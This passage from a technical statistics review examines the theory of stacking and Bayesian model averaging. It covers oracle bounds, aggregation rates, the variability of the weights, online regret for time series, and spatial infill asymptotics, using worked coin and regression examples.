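Theorem 3.1 is also weaker than it looks for a fixed list of fixed priors, because any weights, even equal ones, then have the oracle property. The trace of $P_k$ is the model's effective number of parameters, so the second assumption keeps that number bounded as data accumulate. The influence of fixed priors therefore fades, and all candidates end up making the same predictions. Weights matter for priors that tighten with the sample size, which the theorem also allows. Under the g prior, for example, where $S_k=g_k(X^\top X)^{-1}$, candidate $k$ multiplies the least-squares fit by $g_k/(g_k+\sigma^2)$ at every $n$, so candidates with different $g_k$ keep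 making different predictions.

Zulj and colleagues also discuss logistic regression, where an existing oracle theorem would apply if the posterior means converged at rate $1/\sqrt n$. Nobody has proved this rate for misspecified models with observations that are independent but not identically distributed.

### The simulations

Zulj and colleagues ran experiments with samples of 50 and 100. Each outcome depends on 1,000 independent standard normal covariates, with the coefficient of the $j$th covariate proportional to $j^{-3/2}$ and noise of variance 1, a design taken from Hansen. The candidate models use only 14 of the covariates. One list has 100 models with g priors, with $g$ ranging from 0.01 to 1,000, and another has seven models with Student-t priors. The experiments cover seven signal strengths, at which the covariates explain between 20% and 80% of the variance. For each strength,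 Zulj and colleagues ran 10,000 replications and measured the squared error of the predicted means for 500 new observations.

On average, stacking did as well as or better than the single candidate with the lowest cross-validation error. The gain was largest with small samples and noisy data. Logistic regressions gave similar results.

These experiments compare stacking with model selection, not with the best possible weights, so they do not measure the oracle ratio. They also involve little misspecification. If the 14 covariates are those with the largest coefficients, the other 986 account for about 0.2% of the signal variance. At $n=100$ and the strongest signal, leaving them out adds about 0.8 to the expected total loss, while estimating 14 coefficients by least squares adds 14. Stacking therefore gains mainly by better choosing how much to shrink the coefficients.

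Neither the theorem nor the simulations cover the log score of predictive distributions. Two forecasts with the same mean but different variances have the same squared error, so every weighting of them has the oracle property. But their log scores can differ widely, and so can the log scores of pools that weight them differently.

### Bounds for a given sample size

An oracle inequality bounds the expected loss at each $n$ by the loss of the best choice, possibly multiplied by a constant, plus a remainder. The best-known example for cross-validation supports the super learner, a form of stacking developed by Mark van der Laan and co-authors. The analyst divides the data into $V$ folds and predicts each fold from a fit to the others. *The joint survival super learner* (2024) gives a version with explicit constants for a squared-error loss on predicted probabilities over a time span $\tau$.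 For a choice among $N$ learners and any $\delta>0$,

$$E[\text{loss}]\le(1+2\delta)\,E[\text{best loss}]+(1+\delta)\,16V\tau\Big(13+\frac{12}\delta\Big)\frac{\log(1+N)}n .$$

The losses are those of models fitted to the training folds. The remainder is only about four times as large for ten thousand learners as for ten, but its constants are very large. With ten folds, ten learners, $\tau=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, it is about $56{,}000/n$, so the inequality gives the rate but guarantees almost nothing in ordinary samples.

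The guarantee also covers only a finite set of choices. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) points out that these can be weight vectors, but that the super learner usually searches the whole simplex. A grid with spacing $1/n$ approximates the simplex with roughly $n^{K-1}$ points for a fixed $K$. The logarithm of that number is $(K-1)\log n$, so the remainder is of order $K\log n/n$, compared with $\log K/n$ for choosing a single model.

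Under misspecification, the best loss does not vanish, so the factor $1+2\delta$ multiplying it matters. Shrinking $\delta$ makes the remainder larger, and even the $\delta$ that best balances the two leaves an excess of order $\sqrt{\log N/n}$. This is why Rigollet (2012), in *Kullback-Leibler aggregation and misspecified generalized linear models*, insists on inequalities in which the best loss has a factor of exactly one.

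Averaging BMA's successive predictive densities gives such an inequality for the log score. By the earlier guarantee, BMA with equal prior probabilities has a total log score at most $\log K$ below that of any candidate over $n+1$ successive predictions. The average is taken over the $n+1$ predictive densities, from the one based on no data to the one based on all $n$ observations. By Jensen's inequality, its expected log score is at most $\log K/(n+1)$ below that of the best single candidate, even if every candidate is wrong. Compton, Lugosi and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation*, describe this method, the progressive mixture rule, for candidates with fixed densities. *Lower bounds and aggregation in density estimation* proves that no method can improve on the order $\log K/n$.

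### Ten candidates or a thousand

Alexandre Tsybakov worked out in 2003 how small the remainder can be in regression with normal errors, for the best method and the least favourable truth. Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp (2007), in *Aggregation for Gaussian regression*, extend the results to fixed explanatory variables. Up to constants, the smallest remainders are:

- $\log K/n$ for matching the best single candidate;
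- $K/n$ for matching the best convex combination if $K\le\sqrt n$, and $\sqrt{\log(1+K/\sqrt n)/n}$ if $K>\sqrt n$;
- $K/n$ for matching the best linear combination, whose weights can take any value.

The square root in the rate for convex combinations arises because an average of a few candidates can approximate the optimal combination of many. If the predictions are bounded, drawing $m$ candidates at random with the optimal weights as probabilities and averaging them equally raises the squared error by an amount of order $1/m$. Finding $m$ good candidates among $K$ adds about $m\log K/n$ to the error. The sum of these two terms is smallest when $m$ is near $\sqrt{n/\log K}$, where it is of order $\sqrt{\log K/n}$.

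| Observations | Candidates | Best single candidate | Best convex combination | Best linear combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0023 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0069 | 0.059 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.00023 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.00069 | 0.015 | 0.10 |

At 10,000 observations, going from 10 to 1,000 candidates multiplies the remainder by 3 when selecting a single candidate, by about 15 for a convex combination and by 100 for a linear one. These factors omit constants and describe the worst case, so they show how the remainder scales but don't predict how much an analyst will lose.

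Rigollet obtains nearly the same rates for KL divergence, and his lower bounds match them except for a logarithmic factor in the convex case. His results cover generalized linear models such as logistic regression, and they do not assume that the true regression function is a combination of the candidates. But he combines the candidates on the scale of the natural parameter, which for a coin is the log odds. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3 on the two coin models, this method gives a probability of heads of 0.614, while the pool gives 0.6.

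His estimator reaches the rate $\log K/n$ by maximising the sum of the combination's log-likelihood and the weighted average of the candidates' own log-likelihoods. He also notes that neither choosing the candidate with the highest likelihood nor maximising the likelihood over the simplex achieves this rate in general.

Dalalyan and Sebbar (2017), in *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation in Mixture Density Estimation by Maximum Likelihood*, come closest to stacking with the log score. They choose the weights of a pool by maximising its average log score, and the true density need not be a pool of the candidates. With $K$ candidates and $n$ observations, if every candidate density lies between positive constants $m$ and $M$, the expected shortfall relative to the optimal pool is at most $c\sqrt{\log K/n}$, with $c\le20(M/m)^3+8$. A bound of order $K\log K/n$ also holds when the candidates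 are sufficiently distinct. For ten densities between 0.2 and 0.8, the bound on $c$ is 1,288. The shortfall between two such pools cannot exceed $\log4=1.386$, so the first bound is informative only with more than about two million observations.

Real predictive densities often have no positive lower bound. Compton and colleagues avoid this condition by mixing a small share, $1/n$, of the equally weighted pool into every pool before maximising the likelihood. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall relative to the optimal pool is then at most

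$$\frac{43K\log^2(3nK)+22\log(3nK)\log(1/\delta)}n .$$

According to the paper, the best possible rate is still unknown when the truth is not a pool of the candidates. In the earlier example of a general law and 100 successes in a row, the paper's smoothing would give the rival model a weight of 0.005, so a first failure would no longer have probability zero.

All these bounds treat the candidates as fixed. They apply directly if the analyst fits the models to one sample and chooses the weights on another. Leave-one-out stacking uses the same data for both, so a bound for it must also account for errors in fitting the models.

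### Should the weights sum to one?

Le and Clarke argue against requiring the weights to sum to one, using an example from Merlise Clyde. Two candidate models each use one of two orthogonal regressors, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Under the constraint, stacking gives each model a weight of one half, so the combined prediction is $\frac12x_1\hat\beta_1+\frac12x_2\hat\beta_2$. The correct prediction is the sum of the two fits, so both weights should be 1.

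In large samples, each model's weight is its regressor's share of the variation that the two regressors explain together, so each weight is one half when they explain equal amounts. Suppose that each regressor contributes a variance of 1 and the noise has variance 1. Either model alone then has an expected squared prediction error of 2, compared with 1.5 for the stacked prediction and 1 for the sum of the two fits.

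Le and Clarke therefore drop the constraint for most of their results and also allow negative weights, arguing that a larger set of combinations can only predict better. This is true of the best weights, but estimated weights can predict worse. In the table, with 1,000 candidates and 10,000 observations, estimating the weights adds 0.10 to the loss when they are unrestricted and 0.015 when they are on the simplex. Dalalyan and Sebbar show that the simplex also helps when the optimal weights are concentrated on $D$ sufficiently distinct candidates, because estimation then adds only about $D\log K/n$ to the loss, without a penalty term. Bunea and colleagues conclude that none of the three targets is best in general. They propose a penalised least-squares method that nearly attains all three rates at once, although their inequalities multiply the best loss by a factor slightly above one.

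The constraint is harder to drop for predictive distributions. Weights of 1 and 1 on two densities produce a function that integrates to 2, and doubling any density adds 0.693 to every log score without improving the forecast. Weights that sum to one but include a negative value can sometimes help. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and two models put that probability at 0.8 and 0.2. Weights of 7/6 on the first model and −1/6 on the second match the truth exactly, whereas nonnegative weights that sum to one can't give heads a probability above 0.8. But a weight above 4/3 on the first model would give tails a negative probability.

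In the regression example, an analyst can keep the constraint and add a third candidate that contains both regressors. Stacking can then give that model all the weight.

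## The sampling distribution of stacking weights and its effect on the score

The bounds in the previous section hold for the least favourable truth, and their constants are too large to be informative for ordinary samples. For a fixed list of candidates and a given truth, we can calculate directly how far the stacking weights usually lie from the optimal weights and how much this distance worsens the score.

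The coin with a true probability of 0.6 is the simplest case. If the observed share of heads, $h/n$, lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the stacking weight on the high model makes the pool match that share, so the weight is $(h/n-0.2)/0.6$. The share has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.24/n}$, so the weight has a standard deviation of $0.82/\sqrt n$. After 100 tosses this is 0.08, so weights of 0.6 and 0.75 are both ordinary results when the optimal weight is 2/3.

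### Weights strictly between 0 and 1

Take two candidates with fixed densities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and suppose that the optimal weight $w^*$ on the first is unique and lies strictly between 0 and 1. Let $p^*$ be the optimal pool. At the optimum, the log density of the pool changes with the weight at the rate

$$g(y)=\frac{p_1(y)-p_2(y)}{p^*(y)}.$$

The expected value of $g(Y)$ is zero, because $G$ is flat at its maximum. In a sample, the average $\bar g_n$ of the $g(y_i)$ is usually not quite zero, so the stacking weight $\hat w$ moves away from $w^*$ until the slope of the average score is zero. Near $w^*$ that slope falls at the rate $A=E[g(Y)^2]$, by the formula for $G''$ given earlier. Therefore

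$$\hat w-w^*\approx\frac{\bar g_n}{A},\qquad \sqrt n\,(\hat w-w^*)\Rightarrow N\!\left(0,\frac1A\right),$$

where the arrow denotes convergence in distribution. The limit follows from the central limit theorem, since $\bar g_n$ is an average of independent terms with mean zero and variance $A$.

When a model is wrong, the curvature of the expected log score usually differs from the variance of the log score's slope, and the limiting variance of an estimate depends on both. Here the two quantities are equal even if the pool cannot match the true distribution, because the pooled density is linear in the weight. For the coin, $g$ is 1 for heads and −1.5 for tails, so $A=0.6+0.4\times2.25=1.5$, which gives the same standard deviation of $0.82/\sqrt n$.

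Stacking weights are noisier when the candidates overlap. For candidates $N(3,1)$ and $N(4,1)$ with the truth $N(3.4,1)$, $A$ is about 0.71, so the weight on $N(4,1)$ has a standard deviation of about $1.18/\sqrt n$. With 100 observations, this weight typically lies about 0.12 from its optimal value of 0.38.

### Estimating the models first

Candidates with parameters add a source of error. Let $\gamma$ collect the parameters of all the models, with pseudo-true value $\gamma^*$ and estimate $\hat\gamma$. The expansion gains a term:

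$$\hat w-w^*\approx\frac1A\Big(\bar g_n+C^\top(\hat\gamma-\gamma^*)\Big).$$

The vector $C$ contains the derivatives of $\partial G/\partial w$ with respect to the parameters, so $C/A$ is the rate at which the optimal weight shifts as the parameters change. If each model is fitted by maximum likelihood, $\hat\gamma-\gamma^*$ is approximately $J^{-1}\bar m_n$, where $\bar m_n$ is the average slope of the models' own log densities and $J$ is their curvature. The limiting variance of the weight is then

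$$\frac1{A^2}\operatorname{Var}\big(g+C^\top J^{-1}m\big).$$

Zischke and colleagues derive this variance for general combination parameters. The correction term in their printed formula has the wrong sign, as the inverse matrix in their derivation shows. They conclude that an analyst can ignore model fitting when calculating standard errors for the weights only if $C=0$, that is, if small changes in the parameters do not change the optimal weight.

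Suppose the analyst has to estimate the 0.8 in the high coin model, and uses $\hat\theta$, the share of heads in $n$ tosses of another coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The stacking weight becomes $(h/n-0.2)/(\hat\theta-0.2)$, and its standard deviation rises from $0.82/\sqrt n$ to $0.93/\sqrt n$. If $\hat\theta$ is at least $h/n$, the pool still gives heads a probability of $h/n$, so the error in $\hat\theta$ changes the weight without making the prediction worse. When the analyst uses the same data to estimate the parameters and the weights, the errors are correlated, which can make the weights less variable than they would be with known parameters.

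The same limit holds for stacking in smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, because leave-one-out prediction and averaging over the posterior change the slope of the score only by amounts of order $1/n$. Finite samples are harder to analyze, and Yao lists how to treat cross-validation's variance as an open question for stacking. The limit also requires the candidates to converge to different densities. For the nested pairs of earlier sections, $A$ is zero, and the weights vary from sample to sample however large $n$ is.

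### When an optimal weight is zero

Because the average score is concave, stacking gives model 1 a weight of exactly zero whenever the score does not rise as the weight leaves zero. This happens when

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p_1(y_i)}{p_2(y_i)}\le1 ,$$

which is the earlier optimality condition with a sample average in place of the expectation.

If the expected ratio is below 1, the average eventually falls below 1 too, so the probability that the weight is zero tends to one. For a coin with a true probability of 0.9, the low model gets a positive weight in only 0.08% of data sets of 100 tosses.

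The expected ratio is exactly 1 if model 2 is true, and also in borderline cases such as the two normal candidates when the truth has variance 0.2. If the ratio has a finite variance, the average ratio is then at most 1 in about half of all large samples, and the weight in those samples is exactly zero. In the rest, the weight follows the positive half of a normal distribution with variance $1/(An)$. *Non-standard boundary behaviour in two-component mixture models* (2024) points out, for two fixed densities, that the limit cannot be Gaussian if the estimate equals the boundary value with positive probability.

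When the ratio of the rival's density to the true density has infinite variance, the rival gets zero weight in more than half of large samples. Suppose the truth is $N(0,1)$ and the rival is $N(0,4)$. The ratio is very large for outcomes far from zero, but most samples contain too few of these outcomes to bring the average ratio up to its expected value of 1. The probability that the rival gets zero weight tends to 3/4. For a rival $N(0,s^2)$ with $s^2>2$, it tends to $1-1/s^2$.

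An optimal weight near the boundary also causes trouble. If the coin's true probability is 0.78, the optimal weight on the high model is 0.97, yet the stacking weight is exactly 1 in more than a third of data sets of 100 tosses. A confidence interval based on the normal limit would be badly wrong in this case. Canen and Song (2025), in *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight*, construct a confidence set that remains valid however close the optimal weights are to the boundary, and also when several weight vectors are optimal. For each vector on the simplex, they measure the distance from the estimated slopes of the objective to the nearest slopes that would make that vector optimal. The set contains every vector whose distance is below a chi-squared threshold, which can be computed without simulation. Their forecasting example uses squared error.

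### Why errors in the weights cost little

At an optimum strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of $G$ is zero, so the shortfall relative to the optimal pool depends on the square of the error:

$$G(w^*)-G(\hat w)\approx\tfrac12A(\hat w-w^*)^2 .$$

The squared error of the estimated weight averages $1/(An)$, so the expected shortfall is $1/(2n)$ for any two fixed candidates, whatever the curvature $A$. A flatter expected score increases the average squared error, but reduces the loss from a given error by the same factor. At $n=100$, the coin and the two normal candidates both lose about 0.005 nats per observation, although the weight is nearly 50% more variable for the normals.

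For $K$ fixed candidates that all have positive optimal weights and linearly independent densities, the expected shortfall is approximately $(K-1)/(2n)$ when $n$ is large. With ten candidates and 1,000 observations, this is 0.0045 nats. The worst-case rate for short lists is also of order $K/n$, but its constants are very large. The approximation gives no guarantee at a particular sample size.

If the high coin model is true, the stacking weight is exactly 1 in half of the data sets, which have no shortfall. The other half have an average shortfall of $1/(2n)$, so the overall average is about $1/(4n)$. BMA's expected shortfall is much smaller in this case, falling roughly like $0.8^n$, because only data sets in which heads have almost no lead add much to it.

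The table gives the expected shortfall against the truth, in nats per toss, averaged over data sets.

| True probability of heads | Tosses | Stacking | BMA | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.107 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.193 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.002 | below 0.000000001 | 0.193 |

When the true probability is 0.6, equal weights are close to optimal, and stacking needs about 25 tosses to beat them. When the high model is true, BMA predicts slightly better than stacking at every sample size. Stacking's total loss over $n$ successive predictions grows like $\frac14\log n$, while BMA's stays within the earlier bound of 0.693 nats.

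A loss this small is hard to detect. Equal weights lower the coin forecaster's log score by an average of 0.020 nats per toss relative to the optimal pool, but the difference between the two log scores has a standard deviation of 0.199 on a single toss, so it takes about 390 new tosses for the average difference to reach two standard errors. The difference between the weights, 1/2 and 2/3, reaches two standard errors after about 96 tosses.

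*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* makes the stronger claim that standard tests of forecast accuracy cannot distinguish weights if the distance between them shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and gives this as the reason equal weights are hard to beat in practice. The proof treats the standard deviation of the score difference as fixed. In the coin example it shrinks as the weights approach each other, so the threshold may be too pessimistic. The tests did have low power in the paper's simulations. When the optimal weight was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights in fewer than half of the data sets at every sample size below 1,000.

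### Two theorems on combinations with estimated models

With estimated models, the weights are no longer the main source of uncertainty. Let $S(w,\gamma)$ be the expected score of the pool with weights $w$ and model parameters $\gamma$, in the limit of a long series. Two-step combination estimates $\hat\gamma$ by fitting each model alone and then chooses $\hat w$. These estimates converge to $\gamma^*$ and $w^*$. Theorem 1 of Zischke and colleagues states that

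$$S(\hat w,\hat\gamma)-S(w^*,\hat\gamma)=o_p(n^{-1/2}),$$

meaning that the difference becomes negligible relative to $1/\sqrt n$. An analyst who knew the best weights in advance would gain nothing at that scale. The difference is in fact of order $1/n$ in smooth problems, because the slope of $S$ in the weights, evaluated at $w^*$ and $\hat\gamma$, is only of order $1/\sqrt n$, and so is the error in the weights.

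Theorem 2 concerns the total variation of the score. For the two-step combination,

$$\sqrt n\,\big(S(\hat w,\hat\gamma)-S(w^*,\gamma^*)\big)\Rightarrow N(0,\,d^\top Wd),$$

where $d$ is the slope of $S$ in the model parameters at the limit and $W$ is the limiting covariance matrix of $\sqrt n(\hat\gamma-\gamma^*)$. The score of a one-step combination, which fits weights and parameters jointly, varies around its own limit only at order $1/n$.

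The rates differ because $\gamma^*$ is best for each model alone but usually not for the pool. In Geweke and Amisano's example with restricted means, both models have a variance of 3 when fitted alone. Lowering both variances to 2.9 would raise the pool's expected score by about 0.006 nats. The score therefore has a nonzero slope at a variance of 3, and small errors in the variances change it in direct proportion. One-step combination targets a point where all these slopes are zero, so small errors change the score only in proportion to their squares.

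The score of a two-step combination varies around its limiting value at order $1/\sqrt n$. The normal limiting distribution is symmetric, so the score falls above that value about as often as below it. A one-step combination can only score below its limiting value, but that value is at least as high as the two-step one. By Theorem 1, the one-step combination also has the higher expected score with probability tending to one.

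The theorems cover any strictly proper score, one that only the true distribution maximises in expectation, and the pool need not contain the truth. The main conditions are:

- The average scores converge uniformly to smooth limits, and each limit has a single maximiser with nonzero curvature.
- The limiting weights and parameters lie strictly inside their ranges, which rules out an optimal weight of zero.
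- The limits of one-step and two-step combination differ, and $d$ is not zero.

The coin models do not meet the last condition because they have no parameters, so the two methods coincide. Zischke and colleagues leave the case of equal limits open. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* drops the requirement on the weights. It shows that the weights still converge at rate $1/\sqrt n$ when some optimal weights are zero, and that their error still has a negligible effect on the score at that order. Both papers' results are for large samples. In small samples, a jointly fitted mixture can perform worse than stacking.

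### The theorems in simulated and real series

Zischke and colleagues tested the theorems on a simulated series. Each value is half the previous value plus a normal shock whose variance is 0.2 plus 0.75 times the square of the previous shock. They cut off values beyond ±5, about 0.35% of the total. One candidate, an autoregressive (AR) model, has the correct dependence on the previous value but a constant variance. The other, an ARCH model, has a changing variance but a constant mean. No pool of the two matches the true process, since a mixture of two different normal forecasts is not normal.

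The simulations used 1,000 replications for sample sizes $n$ from 500 to 2,000, and each combination was scored on $100n$ further observations. One-step combination had a smaller expected shortfall in log score than two-step combination, and its variance multiplied by $n$ kept falling as $n$ increased, as the faster rate implies. Fixing the two-step weight at its limiting value made almost no difference to the mean or the variance of the score.

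Knowing the limiting weight did matter in one case, when the combination was fitted to a score that emphasises the lowest 20% of outcomes and then judged by the ordinary log score. The fitted weights do not maximise the log score, so its slope in the weights is not zero and errors in the weights have a first-order effect on it.

Zischke and colleagues also fitted the same two candidates to daily S&P 500 returns from 1988 to 2016 and scored them on 2017 to 2021. One-step combination averaged 3.289 nats per day, against 3.186 for two-step. In the first half of 2020, with the models fitted to data through 2019, one-step averaged 2.085 and two-step 1.739. The reported intervals reflect estimation error but not the choice of evaluation period, and the gaps come from one market.

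The gain was smaller with better candidates. When *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* pools two stronger volatility models fitted to returns from 1990 to 2004, one-step combination scores 3.3596 nats per day and two-step combination scores 3.3459, a difference of 0.014. Equal weights score 3.3481. The paper calls these training-set scores, but they are probably averages over the test period, 2005 to 2019, because the two-step weights score below equal weights, which optimised weights cannot do on the data used to choose them.

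## Time series, spatial data and weights that vary with the input

The convergence proof for independent data depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the observations is the same in any order. Because of exchangeability, the proof needs to examine only one left-out observation. Independence ensures that the remaining observations carry no information about the left-out observation's random error. Time series and spatial data usually violate both conditions because nearby observations resemble each other.

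In a time series, leave-one-out prediction can favour the model that forecasts worse. Suppose that each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus normal noise, and that the series has mean zero and variance 1. A model with this structure forecasts the next value with an error variance of 0.19. If the analyst removes one value from the middle of the series, the same model can use the neighbours on both sides, and its error variance falls to 0.105. A rival model ignores the past and predicts from an outside variable, with an error variance of 0.15 in both cases. The rival scores 0.118 nats higher per observation in forecasting but 0.178 nats lower in leave-one-out prediction.

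### Scores that match the prediction task

For ordered data, one-step-ahead scores replace leave-one-out scores. The analyst uses the first $t_0$ observations only to train the models and chooses the weights by maximising

$$\frac1{T-t_0}\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\log\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},M_k).$$

Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) note in *Bayesian Ensembling* that stacking closely resembles the density pools econometricians already used. In a rolling version, such as the one in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020), the analyst fits the models and weights, forecasts the next value, moves the sample forward by one observation and repeats.

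The held-out data should be about as far from the training data as the future outcomes will be. In a study of US election polls, Yao and colleagues wanted forecasts one week ahead, so they scored each poll with models fitted only to polls at least a week older. On a map, a single left-out point usually has close neighbours, so its score is a poor guide to predictions for an unsampled area, and leaving out a whole block of locations is a better test. When the aim is to predict for a new group, Yao and colleagues recommend leaving out an entire group, such as all the polls from one state.

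### Convergence in a stationary series

A proof for time series needs conditions that make past scores informative about future ones, usually stationarity and ergodicity. Stationarity means that the distribution of any stretch of the series is the same wherever it starts, and ergodicity means that averages along one long series converge to expectations. Suppose also that each candidate's parameter estimates converge, that its forecasts depend less and less on the remote past, and that an integrable function bounds the log densities. The ergodic theorem then replaces the law of large numbers, and the average one-step-ahead score of every fixed pool converges to its expected value. The concavity argument for the weights is unchanged, so the estimated weights converge to the best constant weight vector for one-step-ahead forecasts.

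Without ergodicity, the limit of the weights can vary between series. Suppose someone draws one of two coins at random, with probabilities of heads of 0.4 and 0.7, and tosses it forever. The series is stationary but not ergodic. With the low and high coin models as candidates, the weight on the high model converges to 0.33 if the first coin is drawn and 0.83 if the second is. Each limit is best for its own series, but a forecaster who had to fix one weight before the draw would choose 0.58.

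The optimal weights must also be unique. In a simulation from *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, each value depends on the previous two, with coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. One candidate uses only the previous value and the other only the value before that. If both coefficients are zero, the two candidates converge to the same forecast and the weight between them is arbitrary. The series is stationary if $\phi_2$ lies between −1 and $1-|\phi_1|$. The simulation's coefficients are chosen to avoid both non-stationarity and arbitrary weights, by minimising a function that becomes infinite at the boundaries of the stationary region and where both coefficients are zero.

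### Guarantees without a random process

Stationarity is hard to verify, and many real series lack it. Another approach makes no assumption about how the data arise. The forecaster chooses weights $w_t$ before seeing $y_t$, and cumulative regret measures how far the total log score falls below that of the best fixed weights in hindsight:

$$R_T=\max_w\sum_{t=1}^T\log\sum_k w_k\,p_{t,k}-\sum_{t=1}^T\log\sum_k w_{t,k}\,p_{t,k},$$

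where $p_{t,k}$ is the density that model $k$ gave to $y_t$ one step ahead. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average score catches up with that of the best fixed pool, even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

Waxman and colleagues show that this is exactly the problem of online portfolio selection. Each model corresponds to a stock, and regret is the gap in log wealth. Algorithms and bounds from finance and optimisation therefore apply directly to stacking.

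One such algorithm, Soft-Bayes, updates the weights by

$$w_{t+1,k}=w_{t,k}\left(1-\eta+\eta\,\frac{p_{t,k}}{\sum_j w_{t,j}\,p_{t,j}}\right),$$

with a learning rate $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\eta=1$ gives BMA. If the two coin models start with equal weights and the first toss is heads, BMA raises the weight on the high model from 0.5 to 0.8, while Soft-Bayes with $\eta=0.1$ raises it to 0.53. The optimality condition explains why slow updates suit stacking. At the optimal pool, the expected ratio of each used model's density to the pool's is 1, so the weights don't drift on average, and small steps keep them near that point.

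The guarantees depend on the algorithm, the benchmark and whether the ratio of each model's density to the pool's has an upper limit.

| Method | Benchmark | Assumption on the densities | Regret after $T$ predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA, equal prior probabilities | Best single model | None | At most $\log K$ |
| Soft-Bayes | Best fixed pool | None | Order $\sqrt T$ |
| Exponentiated gradient | Best fixed pool | Bounded ratios | Order $\sqrt T$ |
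| Online Newton step | Best fixed pool | Bounded ratios | Order $\log T$ |

For the two coin models, the ratio never exceeds 4, so the logarithmic rate holds for every sequence of tosses, including the one with ever longer runs, on which the stacking weights never converge. Stacking's total loss grows at the same rate for independent data.

Waxman and colleagues sharpen the earlier guarantee by showing that BMA's regret against the model with the highest marginal likelihood equals the logarithm of that model's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. With equal prior probabilities, this model's posterior probability is at least $1/K$, so the regret is never negative and BMA's total log score never exceeds that of the best single model. BMA's regret against the best fixed pool can grow in proportion to $T$, as it does for the coin with a true probability of 0.6, but stacking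 loses more than BMA when one candidate is true.

A hybrid method treats the BMA forecast and the sequentially stacked forecast as two models and applies BMA to them. Its total log score is at most $\log 2$ below that of the stacked forecast and at most $\log K+\log 2$ below that of the best of the $K$ candidate models. With ten candidates, the second bound is 3.0 nats over the whole series.

Low regret doesn't imply that the weights converge, and the best fixed pool may be poor if conditions change. In a robotics data set whose inputs shift over time, Waxman and colleagues found a median log score of 0.61 per observation for BMA and 0.66 for the best fixed weights in hindsight. A version of the online Newton step that discounts old data scored 0.73. Exponentiated gradient scored 0.56, even after being modified for stability.

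### Denser sampling in a fixed region

Geostatisticians often study what happens as sampling becomes denser within a fixed region, a setting they call infill asymptotics. New observations lie ever closer to old ones, so they add much information about the local surface but little about some of the parameters. Zhang, Tang and Banerjee (2023), in *Bayesian Geostatistics Using Predictive Stacking*, analyse stacking in this setting. In their basic model, the outcome at location $s$ is

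$$y(s)=z(s)+\varepsilon(s).$$

The latent process $z$ is a random surface with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, which geostatisticians call the nugget. The correlation between two points on the surface falls with distance at a rate $\phi$, and $\nu$ controls the surface's smoothness. Each candidate fixes $\phi$, $\nu$ and the ratio $\delta^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$, so the posterior for the remaining unknowns has a closed form. Stacking then combines the candidates from a grid of these values.

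The theorems assume that a model of this family generated the data, although the candidates may fix the wrong $\phi$ and $\delta^2$. Under each candidate, the expected squared error in predicting $z$ at a new location is the sum of the squared error of the posterior mean, the posterior variance and a remainder that tends to zero. If the first two terms also tend to zero, every candidate recovers the latent surface, even with the wrong parameters.

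Zhang and colleagues only partly establish these two conditions. They prove that the first part vanishes for an evenly spaced grid on a line, assuming an unproved conjecture that observations outside a fixed interval hardly affect prediction at its centre. For the second part, they rely on numerical calculations with up to 24,300 locations, in which the posterior variance fell as the sample grew.

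Under these conditions, the stacked mean's expected squared error in predicting a new outcome tends to $\tau^2$, the lowest possible value. With a similar condition on the left-out locations, the average leave-one-out error tends to the same limit. However, the proof works for any non-negative weights that sum to one, including equal weights, so the theorems support the candidates more than the method of weighting them.

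For stacking with the log score, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the KL divergence of the stacked prediction is at most the weighted average of the candidates' divergences. This bound holds for any weights because the logarithm is concave. For the coin with a true probability of 0.6, the bound at the optimal weights is 0.197 nats, although the stacked prediction matches the truth exactly and so has zero divergence.

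### Parameters that stacking cannot recover

Under each candidate, the posterior for the nugget concentrates on its true value $\tau_0^2$, but the posterior for the surface variance $\sigma^2$ concentrates on $\tau_0^2/\delta^2$. If both true variances are 1, the posterior for the surface variance concentrates on 2 when $\delta^2=0.5$ and on 0.5 when $\delta^2=2$. The proof rotates the data into $n$ uncorrelated coordinates. Coordinate $i$ has true variance $\sigma_0^2\lambda_i+\tau_0^2$, but its variance under the candidate is $\sigma^2(\lambda_i+\delta^2)$. As sampling gets denser, $\lambda_i$ tends to zero for nearly all coordinates, so the candidate fits well only if $\sigma^2\delta^2$ is close to $\tau_0^2$.

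Data from a fixed region also cannot determine $\phi$, which sets the range of the spatial correlation. In up to three dimensions, no amount of such data can distinguish two models with the same nugget, $\nu$ and $\sigma^2\phi^{2\nu}$. With $\nu=0.5$, for example, a surface with variance 1 and $\phi=20$ is indistinguishable from one with variance 2 and $\phi=10$. Full Bayesian inference has the same difficulty, and its intervals for $\phi$ were wide in the simulations. Stacking has the further problem that its weights are not probabilities for the grid values. Estimates of $\phi$ from the weights were unstable or biased, and the stacked posterior for $\sigma^2$ had several peaks whose positions depended on the grid.

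These failures hardly affected the predictions. In simulations with up to 900 locations and 64 candidates, stacked densities had log scores close to those of full Bayesian inference, and only about four candidates had weights above 0.001. Choosing the weights was about 430 times faster than sampling the parameters, although the two programs were written in different programming languages.

Zhang and colleagues tested stacking on satellite measurements of airborne particles around Los Angeles. They hid the values at 4,146 pixels, using the cloud pattern from another day, and predicted them. The typical error was 0.010 for stacking and 0.015 for a random forest, but the 95% intervals from stacking covered only 82% of the hidden values. Clouds hide whole patches, which may make prediction harder than the cross-validation suggested.

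### Weights that depend on the input

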